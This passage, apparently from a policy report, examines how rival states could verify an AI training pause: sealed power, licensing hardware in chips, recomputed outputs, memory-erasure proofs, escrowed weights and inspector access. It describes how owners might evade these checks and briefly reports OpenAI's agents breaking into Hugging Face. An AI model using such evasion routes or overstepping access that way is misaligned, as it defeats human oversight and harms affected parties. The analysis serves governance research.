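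This is the easiest of the claims to verify because inspectors don't have to understand the owner's software or see its data. But measuring power for the whole building could miss a small number of running chips. At about 1 kilowatt per chip, the 20,000-chip cluster from the earlier examples draws 20 megawatts. With the chips off, the building still needs some power for lights, alarms and pumps. If the parties allowed 200 kilowatts for this, the owner could secretly run about 200 chips instead, which at 40% utilization would reach the draft's 10²⁴ FLOP limit in 145 days. Cutting power to the racks separately from the rest of the building would prevent this.

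Inspectors also have to learn of a restart quickly. All 20,000 chips together would reach the same limit in about 35 hours, so a monthly visit could find the broken seal weeks too late. Cameras and meters that send alarms off-site would help, but inspectors would still have to travel to the site. The draft suggests keeping every declared cluster within 12 hours of an airport with international flights, which leaves little time to spare once the flight is included. Resident inspectors, like the two that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at each commercial nuclear power plant, would be faster.

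Inspectors must also know that the chips are still in the building, since an owner could swap working chips for broken ones. Under the draft, owners would register their chips, with serial numbers where available, update the register at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any. Broken and surplus chips would count as working until inspectors had overseen their destruction, so that an owner could not write off good chips as scrap and use them elsewhere. Inspectors could also pick machines at random and switch them on under supervision to see whether they work.

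Guarding an idle data center costs far less than its owner loses by keeping it idle. Ten inspectors at $130,000 each would cost $1.3 million a year, about a hundredth of the $124 million in value that the idle cluster loses each year. The owner also gives up whatever its customers would have paid. The pressure to restart grows as these losses add up. Scher and colleagues decided against shutting off all AI chips partly for this reason. They think inspectors can track chips and check their use well enough that the longer breakout time from a full shutoff isn't clearly worth the cost.

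### The chips need permission to run

States could have manufacturers build a switch into the chips instead of guarding one outside them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that combines limits in the hardware with tracking of chips and cloud customers, and with legal controls on exports and production. One of the hardware limits is offline licensing, in which each license lets a chip do a fixed amount of computation, after which the chip stops until its owner gets another license. The owner can deliver the license on a storage device, so the method also works in a data center with no internet connection. An authority would start a pause by refusing renewals and end it by granting them again.

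Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes how this could work inside a chip:

1. The manufacturer spreads thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, among the circuits that do the calculations. Each block starts with an allowance of zero when the chip is switched on.
2. A block generates a random number, which the owner passes to the licensing authority.
3. If the authority approves, it uses a secret key to sign a license for that number.
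4. The block checks the signature against a public key that is built into its wiring, then increases its allowance.
5. Each operation the block handles uses up part of the allowance. At zero, the block stops doing its share of the chip's work, such as directing data to the right place.

The random number stops the owner from reusing an old license. The chip stops by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in a hidden, shielded building. To keep using the chip without a license, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would add only about 0.5% to the area of a chip like the H100.

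How quickly a pause took effect would depend on the allowance. With a day's worth left, the 20,000-chip cluster could still do about 7 × 10²³ FLOP at 40% utilization. Because the allowance counts operations instead of hours, an owner could collect licenses while the chips were idle and use them all after the pause began, unless designers capped the allowance.

An attacker might use voltage or laser pulses to make a block skip its check, rewire the chip with an ion beam, sabotage the design at the factory, or find a flaw in the signature method. Petrie suggests mixing several kinds of block, including some that use no cryptography, so that one flaw would not unlock the whole chip. But the design is mainly meant to stop a secret private project with a budget of about $1 billion. Petrie treats a state that openly attacks chips it holds as a harder case, which is the one that matters if a government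 abandons an agreement. The paper presents a design but no working chip.

The parties would also have to decide who holds the signing keys. If every license needed both American and Chinese signatures, either government could shut down the other's data centers, but if one signature were enough, neither could stop the other. Petrie suggests that using the keys should require several independent parties to cooperate. With three parties, two signatures could suffice, but each government would then worry that the third party might side with its rival. Anyone who stole enough keys could issue unlimited licenses, and if all the keys were lost, the chips would never run again.

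Existing chips have no such blocks. Al Ramiah and colleagues estimated in 2025 that manufacturers could add licensing through firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip, with less than a year of research. Intel already lets customers unlock extra features of its Xeon processors in a similar way. But Al Ramiah and colleagues rate the firmware version's resistance to tampering as low, and Scher and colleagues point out that owners could refuse to install the update. Inspectors would therefore need access to the chips, which would also let them seal the power supply.

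Under a cap on operations, the hardware counts the computation that goes into a training run and stops the run when it reaches a fixed total. If each chip only counted its own work, a developer could stay under the cap by dividing the run among more chips. The flexible hardware-enabled guarantees described earlier could prevent this by giving each intermediate result a receipt that records how much computation went into it. Adding up the receipts, from the random starting weights to the finished model, would give the total for the whole run. The authority could raise the cap through a firmware update, so it would also have to stop anyone else from using an update to remove the cap. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect the secure hardware to need several more years of research.

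They also propose model locking. Chips would encrypt the weights during training, and only authorized chips could decrypt and run the model. An outside body would hold the key needed to release the model more widely. This could make a stolen file useless, but the developer could still run the model on its authorized chips, so a lock doesn't show that a model is out of use unless those chips are off too.

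### Only the earlier model is in service

If a developer returns to a permitted earlier model, inspectors could check it as they would an inference-only data center, using a registered hash, network taps and recomputed samples. They would also need to confirm that the registered file is the earlier model, because the developer might have retrained the old model on the newer one's answers and kept the old name. They could rule this out by matching the file's hash to one filed when the model first went into service, or to the hash of the last snapshot from a verified training run. If neither existed, they could compare the file's answers with ones that customers saved before the rollback, but this would be weaker evidence because customers don't know the server settings needed for an exact match.

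In Cankaya's tests, recomputation reproduced honest results exactly, so a single unexplained mismatch would be enough to start an investigation. Cankaya also points to DiFR, a method that works when the results match only approximately. It feeds a whole recorded answer through the model at once, which is faster than regenerating it word by word. DiFR can detect whether an operator has quantized the model. A newer model would usually differ from the registered one more than a quantized copy does, so it should be easier to detect.

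With exact matching, the detection rate depends on how often the operator uses the newer model, just as it depends on the share of false segments in a training run. A careful operator might use the newer model for only one request in 100,000. The verifier would then need about 300,000 random checks for a 95% chance of including at least one of that model's answers. With the 100-billion-weight model from the earlier example, 100 H100s could recompute that many answers in about two and a half hours.

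Zero-knowledge proofs could also replace recomputation here, but they are slower. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one A100, an older Nvidia chip, to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed 2,048 tokens correctly.

These checks cover only the servers behind the taps. A developer could serve the old model to the public while its staff used the new one in another building. Cankaya's list of rules that states might adopt would therefore require approval for internal use as well.

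Inspectors could also look for a second model in the memory of the monitored servers. Once a server has loaded the registered weights, they know roughly how much space should be left. They could fill that space with random data and then ask the server for pieces of it. If the server couldn't return them, something else would be taking up the space.

The server might pass this test by storing the random data on a neighboring machine. The speed of the reply could reveal this, because a server reads its own memory in about 70 to 200 billionths of a second but needs one or two millionths to fetch data from another server. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a probe on the network can detect this difference.

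### The weights are gone

The same idea can show that a machine is empty. In a proof of secure erasure, the verifier has the machine fill all its memory with random data, then asks for randomly chosen pieces of it. A machine that had kept a hidden file would have no room for some of the data. Suppose a 2-terabyte model remained on a server with 15 terabytes of disk space. Each request would have a 13% chance of landing on a missing piece, so 30 requests would expose the file with almost 99% probability.

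A rack of servers may have 500 terabytes of storage, which would take two to three hours to fill with random data sent over a connection of 400 gigabits a second. To avoid this delay, the engineering company Amodo Design tried having the machine generate the data itself from a short starting number, as samdorey explains in *Memory Wipes*. A cheating machine could then throw the data away and regenerate each piece when the verifier asked for it. To prevent this, Amodo made each piece depend on a long series of earlier calculations, so that rebuilding it would take longer than the verifier would wait. Rebuilding a piece took at least 65,536 calculations, and the test processor could do about 40,900 in a millisecond.

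Amodo first tried the method on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, cheap computer, and overwrote more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of working memory and all of an attached drive. It then measured how fast a server with Nvidia H200 chips could do the calculations. With the simplest approach, filling 130 gigabytes of memory would have taken 61 hours, because the server had to calculate about 2,000 pieces for every one it stored. Dividing the memory into sections and filling them in parallel was much faster.

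From these measurements, Amodo estimates that wiping the memory of one server with Nvidia's GB200 chips would take about 43 minutes, not counting its disks. With the disks, it could take more than 24 hours. Amodo has not yet timed a full wipe of a GB200 server. Its 1-terabyte test drive took an hour and 35 minutes to fill because it ran at a small fraction of its advertised speed for most of that time. Writing to several disks at once might shorten the wipe. These figures correct an earlier post that left out part of the security requirement.

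Some memory on each server has to hold the software that carries out the wipe. Amodo thinks it can keep this below about 1 gigabyte, but across 1,000 servers that could still add up to about a terabyte, enough to store a model with a trillion weights at one byte each. Inspectors would therefore have to check the remaining software too.

The verifier would also have to test connected machines together, because an owner could move a file from one disk to the next just before the wipe. Amodo's calculations allow a millisecond for each reply. That is too short to rebuild the data, but by Cankaya's figures it is long enough to fetch the data from another server hundreds of times. The verifier would need to set a much shorter deadline or disconnect the network.

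The AI Futures Project's Plan A would regularly wipe memory in data centers that stay open, which could keep hidden training from building up. If the parties limited each rack to sending 10 megabytes a second, a rack would need about 28 hours to send a full set of changes to a trillion weights at one byte each, so a daily wipe would destroy the changes before the rack could finish sending them. The wipe must be short enough to leave time for normal work, and one that lasted 43 minutes would take 3% of the day. To keep wipes short, one suggestion in discussions of Plan A is to keep disks out of the racks and reload approved weights from a separate store after each wipe.

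If the owner is closing the site permanently, inspectors could avoid the slowest part by removing the disks and watching the owner destroy them. Cutting the power clears ordinary working memory soon afterward.

### Why an empty machine proves so little

Even a perfect wipe shows only that particular machines are empty. The owner may have copied the weights before the inspectors arrived. Developers legitimately keep backups, send the weights to every data center that serves the model, and save snapshots during training. The last few snapshots are almost as capable as the finished model. Inspectors need the snapshots to recheck the training run, so they would have to finish rechecking it before the owner deleted them. They would also have to wipe the machines in any sealed room where they had recomputed the model's answers.

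A registered hash is little help in searching for other copies, because an owner could disguise a copy by slightly changing a single weight.

The best evidence would probably be an unbroken record of where the weights had been. If inspectors had guarded and tapped a data center since before training began, and could account for nearly everything that left it, including every terabyte-sized file, a hidden copy would be unlikely. This is an inference from Cankaya's design for monitoring data centers, and no one has demonstrated it for deletion. Such a record also couldn't cover models trained before monitoring began, which include every model developers have today.

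A developer could also prove that it has changed a model and still keep the original weights. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2022) presents a way for a company to prove that it has removed a person's data from a model. The company proves that it followed an agreed procedure, because the finished weights alone can't show which data produced them. The researchers tested this on simple statistical models and small neural networks. A similar proof might one day show that a developer had applied an agreed method for removing a dangerous ability.

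### Locking the weights away instead

In escrow, the owner would encrypt the weights and split the key with the other party. For example, a computer could generate a random number as long as the key for one side's share, then combine that number with the key to make the other side's share. Either share alone looks random, but anyone with both can recover the key.

Al Ramiah and colleagues briefly suggest that several parties could jointly authorize the decryption of a locked model. They don't work out or test a procedure for rival states to put a finished model in escrow, so the procedure below is an inference from how encryption works and from the inspection methods above. The owner would bring the weights to a trusted cluster, which would check their hash, create a key, encrypt the file and give each party a share of the key. The inspectors would then wipe the cluster. Everyone would know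 what the encrypted file contained, but not whether it was the only copy.

Escrow can't rule out hidden copies any better than deletion can. Its main advantage is that the parties can restore the model within hours if they agree to, so an owner risks less by accepting escrow than by deleting the model. Escrow also preserves the model as evidence in case the parties later disagree about what the model could do.

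If two rivals each held half the key to each side's model and one of them cheated, the other could not recover its own model without the cheater's half. The parties could instead make three shares, any two of which would be enough, and give the third to a neutral body. That body and the honest side could then unlock the honest side's model without the cheater's consent. The neutral body could also help one side break the agreement, so both governments would have to trust it.

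The table separates an empty machine from a model with no surviving copies, because the evidence for the two is so different.

| Claim | Method | Maturity | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| These chips are off | Sealed switches, cameras, meters and visits | Nuclear inspectors use the same tools | The owner may swap the chips or restart them before anyone can respond |
| These chips need permission | Expiring licenses or caps on operations | Firmware licensing may be possible soon; stronger hardware is still at the design stage | A state may break the locks, and existing chips don't have them |
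| Only the earlier model is in service | Registered hashes and recomputed answers | Recomputation works in tests; the network taps exist only as a design and a simulation | The newer model may be running elsewhere |
| This machine is empty | Proof of secure erasure | Early tests; times for large servers are estimates | Data may survive in unwiped memory or on connected machines |
| No copy exists | Guarding and monitoring the weights from the start of training | An untested inference | Someone may have made a copy that the records missed |
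| The weights are locked away | Encryption with a divided key | The encryption is standard; its use between rival states is an inference | The owner may have kept an unencrypted copy |

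## How much must inspectors see, and what secrets would they learn?

Almost every check described so far lets a rival see into places that a government would rather keep private. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring must reveal enough to give the monitoring side a good chance of catching a cheater, but not so much that this side would gain by breaking the agreement and exploiting what it had learned.

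In Iraq, no level of inspection was both intrusive enough to reassure other governments and limited enough for Saddam Hussein's government to accept. His government had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow it. The inspectors therefore couldn't reassure other governments, which contributed to the war of 2003. Agreement is easier when rivals can monitor each other without inspections. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces for fear of exposing weaknesses, but the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which they could monitor through espionage.

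Coe and Vaynman express the first requirement as an inequality. If future gains count almost as much as present ones, a state has no reason to cheat secretly when:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ × *G* − *k*

Here λ is the chance that secret work succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring detects it in that period if it has not yet succeeded. *S* is the joint benefit of the agreement, which is the most the other side could offer as a reward and later take away. *G* is how much better off the cheater is succeeding than being punished, and *k* is the cost of the work.

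With invented values of 10 for *S*, 50 for *G* and 1 for *k*, monitoring needs at least a 33% chance of detecting secret work that has a 10% chance of success per period. If the chance of success doubles to 20% and nothing else changes, the required chance of detection rises to 88%. If inspectors with a better than 60% chance of detection would also learn enough to make breaking the agreement worthwhile, an agreement would be possible in the slower case but not in the faster one. AI that speeds up AI research could move two states from the slower case to the faster one.

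In the model, an agreement is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat, if monitoring reveals nothing beyond whether the host is complying. This assumes that the host can give inspectors enough access to detect any cheating, which is doubtful when the cheating may happen in an undeclared building.

### A cluster with several kinds of user

The conflict is worse when the site being inspected also holds unrelated secrets. Daley notes that one training cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs. To check the size of a declared run, inspectors might ask how many chips there are, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are computing. The answers could also reveal how quickly the state can mobilize its computing power, where the bottlenecks are, which buildings support national-security work and how a leading developer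 organizes its training.

The state could ask to exempt its classified work from inspection. Suppose the 20,000-chip cluster from the earlier examples spends 15% of its time on such work. Inspectors could not check 2.16 million chip-hours a month, enough for about 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% utilization, which is three times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. If the limit were 10²⁶ FLOP, the exempt share would need almost three years to reach it, so an agreement with a high limit could tolerate the exemption at a site of this size. Coe and Vaynman similarly argue that a state limited to a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than one limited to none, because cheating would change the balance of power less.

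Moving the classified work to a separate cluster of 3,000 chips would let inspectors look closely at the other 17,000 without seeing military secrets. But the 3,000 exempt chips could do as much hidden training as before.

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, study how a technology's mix of civilian and military uses affects cooperation between states. Daley draws on their work to ask how easily an outsider can tell permitted activity from forbidden activity, and how deeply the technology is embedded in ordinary industry. Missile silos are distinctive and have little to do with industry, while permitted and forbidden biotechnology are hard to tell apart and the field is deeply embedded in industry. Training clusters fall in between because they are easy to spot from outside but do many kinds of work.

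How much inspectors must see also depends on what the agreement limits. Coe and Vaynman expect a ban on producing nuclear material to need less intrusive checks than a ban on turning that material into weapons. Production requires a few large plants, while weapons work is small, quick and easy to disguise at any of many military bases. By the same reasoning, limits on large training runs should be easier to inspect than limits on AI research.

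### Letting inspectors into the companies

Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, propose accepting the loss of secrecy. Under their "whole-lab inspection", American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They would have read-only access to staff messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, and could question employees and walk through data centers. An inspector would see about as much as a company's head of information security. Companies already collect most of this information. According to Choussat and Khoja, who work at the Center for AI Safety, most AI companies even record their employees' screens and keystrokes.

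This access would let inspectors enforce rules that they can't check by counting chips. For example, to limit AI systems' research on their own successors, inspectors could audit the jobs that use the most computing power, restrict how long agents work without supervision, and track how much inference a developer does for itself. They could also read post-training datasets to see which abilities the developer was trying to improve, and allow only approved subjects such as medicine or safety.

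Inspections might give each country's most valuable industrial secrets to its rival, but Choussat and Khoja argue that the rival can steal them anyway. Employees change jobs, publish their research and discuss breakthroughs in company chat rooms. Foreign agencies can bribe or coerce staff, break into networks or plant spyware in hardware before a company buys it. A country that refused inspections and raced ahead would probably lose its secrets too.

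The argument about stolen trade secrets works better for training methods than for other secrets, and it doesn't apply to classified work on the same chips. A spy may get fragments, while resident inspectors would get a complete, up-to-date record. Choussat and Khoja also suggest that if a state refused inspections, its rival could slow it down by poisoning its training data or attacking its chips with malware. Inspectors who had studied the company's networks would know where such an attack would do the most damage, and this is the kind of risk that made Iraq obstruct inspections. Governments might still accept whole-lab inspection if an AI disaster made them fear uncontrolled development more than espionage, which Choussat and Khoja consider plausible.

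Inspectors would also struggle to read everything. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher from another nonprofit, investigated at OpenAI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had six days on site and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents. Greenblatt later wrote that these agents' output was often incomplete, wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Permanent inspectors would have much more time, but their host might try to mislead them. Choussat and Khoja suggest that inspectors could use the company's own AI agents to search for violations, but they would then have to trust a model that the company had trained.

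### Disclosing only a verdict

The trusted clusters, sealed rooms and zero-knowledge proofs described earlier aim instead to keep the records with the host and let the rival learn only whether they passed. A system that worked perfectly would come close to the ideal case in Coe and Vaynman's model, in which monitoring reveals nothing except compliance.

Choussat and Khoja object that a government with physical control of the machines could still defeat such systems, for example by extracting secret keys from the chips. Cankaya's design tries to avoid this weakness, but nobody has built the complete design. States that waited for a solution might wait years while AI development continued.

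Choussat and Khoja think human inspectors could fill the gap for many years while both governments build more sophisticated tools. But inspectors would still know what they had learned after a government revoked their access. A state might therefore open its commercial sites first and keep the most sensitive ones closed until a system that reveals only a verdict was ready. Until then, a larger share of its computing power would go unexplained.

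A verdict also covers only the question asked. Checks in a sealed room can confirm that a run stayed under an agreed limit, but they would not reveal a team's discussions about how to get around the rules. Inspectors might find those discussions by reading staff messages.

### Publishing the research

A third approach is to make most research public, which leaves less for inspectors to steal. The AI Futures Project's Plan A calls for "total research transparency", which Planned Obsolescence, a blog whose author works at METR, explains in detail. Everyone could see almost anything that any AI researcher could see, such as training code or a model's design, and could run any experiment that a researcher could run. The weights would stay secret, even from the researchers, and so would customers' data.

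If AI companies' research were public, outsiders would no longer have to know in advance what to ask. When METR investigated the risks at several AI companies, it had to show how each question related to the danger of a model acting against its developer's wishes, so it couldn't simply ask a company to describe its training process. A friend of the blog's author compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking, "Are you aware of any doors that might be unlocked?" The companies' lawyers and communications staff then reviewed the answers, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss them. Experts at rival companies could examine public research themselves and point out a broken rule almost immediately.

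Planned Obsolescence acknowledges that governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable intellectual property, and that the United States would lose much of its lead over China. Plan A answers that a lead matters most in a race, which joint regulation would end. But the lead would matter again if the agreement collapsed, and by then the methods would be public. Planned Obsolescence expects governments to settle for a more limited system of outside audits.

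Publishing training methods creates another problem for a pause, because a secret project with undeclared chips could use them too. If the methods doubled the project's training efficiency, it could produce a given model in half the time. Publication also would not protect the cluster's classified users, whose secrets include what they use the models for.

### What companies let their chosen evaluators see

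AI companies have recently begun to let outside evaluators work on their premises. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Embedded evaluators would instead examine the evidence and publish their conclusions.

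Six METR employees now have offices, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto what they publish about its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions within narrow categories. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators get less. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, does narrower work and needs approval to publish.

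In November, OpenAI announced arrangements with four organizations. The table includes METR's arrangement at Anthropic for comparison.

| Evaluator and company | What it examines | A main limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Only that run in the first phase |
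| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developer | Four months, with restrictions on interviews and on publishing what staff say |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behavior | Six weeks, with no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

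OpenAI's terms for outside evaluators give the company considerable control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI approves the evaluators Transluce sends, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce takes no payment for the work, will publish a list of the requests OpenAI declined, and will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, says that Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI may also redact confidential evidence from what Apollo publishes, but not just because a finding is unfavorable.

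Critics say this falls well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

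### The redactions of November 2026

Even a company that cooperates with an evaluator it trusts may hide the most important evidence. Over about 11 weeks in late summer and autumn 2026, METR examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed staff to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

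In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that METR said Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details of what was driving the speedup were redacted because they were commercially sensitive and could provide "a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the risks that worried METR.

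The assessment shows that outsiders with deep access can correct a company's public account. It also shows how closely evidence and secrets can overlap, since the best evidence that research is accelerating may be a description of the methods that accelerate it. Readers who can't see that evidence have to rely on METR's judgment, and a rival government has little reason to do so.

### Why a rival's inspector is different

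METR can protect Anthropic's secrets because it has promised to and has no wish to exploit them. Its team at Anthropic keeps its work from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic still withholds the architecture of its models, partly because evaluators may also work for other companies. A foreign inspector, by contrast, would report to the government from which the host most wants to keep its secrets. The host would have to filter information before the inspector saw it, because redacting the public report afterward would not keep it from that government.

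The two also differ in independence. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, and Anthropic is paying Accenture, a consulting company, to be one of them. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund such work or what evaluators should see. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic has said pooled or government funding would be better. An inspector from a rival state would not depend on the company for money or future access, and would have strong reasons to look hard for violations. But that inspector might also exaggerate a minor fault, or ask for records that would mainly help the rival's own developers.

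Embedded evaluation is still useful practice for an agreement between states. Companies are learning which records an outsider needs, how to host one securely and how to settle disputes over access, but only with outsiders who are not adversaries.

### How fear of leaks feeds on itself

Daley considers an agreement that would require much less than inspecting entire labs. The United States and China would declare in advance every training run above a compute threshold. A joint technical body would receive specified records of chip use, compare them with chip inventories, and request access to a site if something looked wrong.

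Even these records could reveal more than the parties intended. Totals over time might show how often a developer runs experiments, and outages might show how reliable a country's computing supply is. An intelligence agency could combine the records with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers to work out when the next model is due. It could also store all this data and analyze it again years later with better AI.

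A government that fears spying will restrict the records it provides, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival's legislature, military or intelligence agencies can then argue that the checks are inadequate. To satisfy them, the rival asks for more access, and the first government becomes more afraid of spying. Better AI analysis may help the rival detect violations, but the rival could also use it to infer more from the same data. Daley concludes that a more capable monitoring system can therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

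Technical evidence alone can't end the argument, because someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. The 1963 dispute over whether to have three or seven inspections was one example. Daley takes another from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. Setting off a nuclear explosion in a large underground cavity weakens its seismic signal, but how well a cheater could use this technique depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of a test ban chose the assumptions most favorable to a cheater and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as a reason to reject the ban. Opponents of an AI agreement could do the same with training spread over many small sites, or with algorithms that need less computation.

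No two states have yet tried to monitor each other's training runs, so the cycle is a forecast based on past negotiations. States have sometimes escaped a similar cycle. In Coe and Vaynman's account, the first round of talks that led to the INF Treaty failed when the parties saw a severe conflict between transparency and security, and an agreement with inspections became possible once they saw the conflict as mild.

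### Separating the signal from the secret

Daley's main remedy is to design monitoring for "filterability". The parties would separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the host could check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. For example, inspectors counted warheads under covers in New START inspections. For AI, a technical body would first specify which adversary the system had to withstand. It would then measure how much information leaked, including when inspectors asked repeated questions or combined the answers with other data, and limit how long anyone could keep the records.

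Even a yes-or-no answer reveals something, so the number of questions inspectors may ask matters. Suppose a rival knows only that a training run used between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP, and inspectors may ask whether it exceeded any figure they choose. If each question halves the remaining range on a logarithmic scale, ten answers are enough to determine the run's size to within 1%. If the parties instead agree beforehand on a single question, such as whether the run exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, the rival learns only whether it did.

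Daley cites recent experiments on "minimal disclosure" that measured such leakage and reduced it in six narrowly defined verification tasks. The experiments are evidence that engineers can test for leakage instead of asking a host to trust the inspectors' promises. But Daley cautions that success in six separate tasks does not show that a whole monitoring system could withstand a hostile state. A real system would combine many kinds of records over several years, and no filter can control what intelligence agencies learn from other sources.

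A second remedy, for exaggerated doubts, is to have experts test proposed ways of cheating under assumptions both sides had accepted beforehand. The experts would disclose who funded the tests, have others repeat them and report the range of uncertainty. For the most sensitive tests, a panel with security clearances or the trust of both sides could publish its conclusions but keep the methods secret, to avoid giving cheats instructions. An opponent who claimed that a state could hide a large run across a thousand small sites would then have to respond to an estimate of the scheme's cost and its chance of detection.

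Daley expects these measures to slow the cycle but not end it. Filtering is a form of monitoring that both sides have to check. The panel would help only if both governments trusted it with their information and believed its account of the uncertainty.

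## Would reporting and rollback make a pause or shutdown agreement easier?

Rivals caught in the cycle of secrecy and suspicion that Daley describes might find it easier to start with modest steps and tighten the checks later. Several writers have proposed an order for such steps, but they disagree about whether a pause should come early or late.

### Three proposed sequences

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty comes with a six-stage path that introduces notices before limits. They call the path a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. In the first stage, the United States and China issue a joint declaration on responsible AI, promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids or hospitals, and start research on verification. In the second, they exchange confidential yearly accounts of their most important AI systems and data centers, and give notice before large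 training runs. In the third, they negotiate limits and test ways to check how chips are used. The treaty takes effect in the fourth. The last two stages are for solving the problems that make superintelligence dangerous and then building it safely.

The treaty itself would require much more than notice. Before a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to let reviewers see all its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve the run in writing. Owners would have 120 days to register every group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents and move it into a declared facility. Existing models could stay in service, but nobody could use more than 10²³ FLOP to train one further. By mid-2025, developers had already trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and the weights of many were public.

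Plan A, which the AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation, not a forecast, puts the pause before most of the negotiation to give the United States and China time to bargain. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the two countries would declare their computing infrastructure, stop all new training while existing models keep running, negotiate for a long time, and then resume training under joint rules. But engineers would have to prepare the monitoring equipment before the halt, which Astral Codex Ten estimates would take one to two years.

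Plan A is also meant to make later progress reversible. New American data centers would be built in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival country could quickly disable them if the deal collapsed.

Daley examines a smaller bargain, in which both countries keep developing AI without a cap. Each declares any training run above a set size in advance and lets the other monitor it, so both get warning of the other's large runs. A government that can't tell what its rival is training may launch an expensive emergency program in response to a rumor. According to Daley, the bargain makes sense if both sides expect development to continue, neither expects a short lead to become a lasting monopoly, and emergency responses would cost more than secrecy is worth.

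| Plan | Reporting | Rollback | Limit on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Notices of large runs in stage two, mandatory reports in stage four | Very little, since existing models stay in service | 10²⁴ FLOP from stage four |
| Plan A | Declarations of chips at the start, public research later | Destruction of new data centers if the deal fails | A full halt, then a ceiling that both countries raise together |
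| Daley | Advance notice of large runs | None | None |

None of the three would have states practice small, reversible limits before a full pause. Friedman's critique of Plan A, *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, comes closer. It recommends starting with reciprocal notices, limited inspections of civilian clusters and concessions that either side can take back.

A government could also begin alone. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He suggests, among other things, making companies reserve 80% of their computing power for customers. If the owner of the 20,000-chip cluster in the earlier examples could use only 4,000 chips for research, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP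 would take two years instead of 145 days. The government could lift the rule at any time, and enforcing it would give officials practice in distinguishing training from inference.

### The argument for starting small

The case for groundwork rests on four claims:

1. Reports give each state a record of its rival's normal activity, so that it can notice changes.
2. Joint trials expose faults in equipment and procedures before an agreement depends on them.
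3. Small reversible limits show how a rival behaves when it has to give something up.
4. Offices, rules and trained staff are already in place when a crisis makes governments want a pause.

If these claims are true, states could verify a pause sooner and with fewer false alarms. But they would still have to want a pause, and Daley stresses that verification can't create a shared interest in restraint where none exists.

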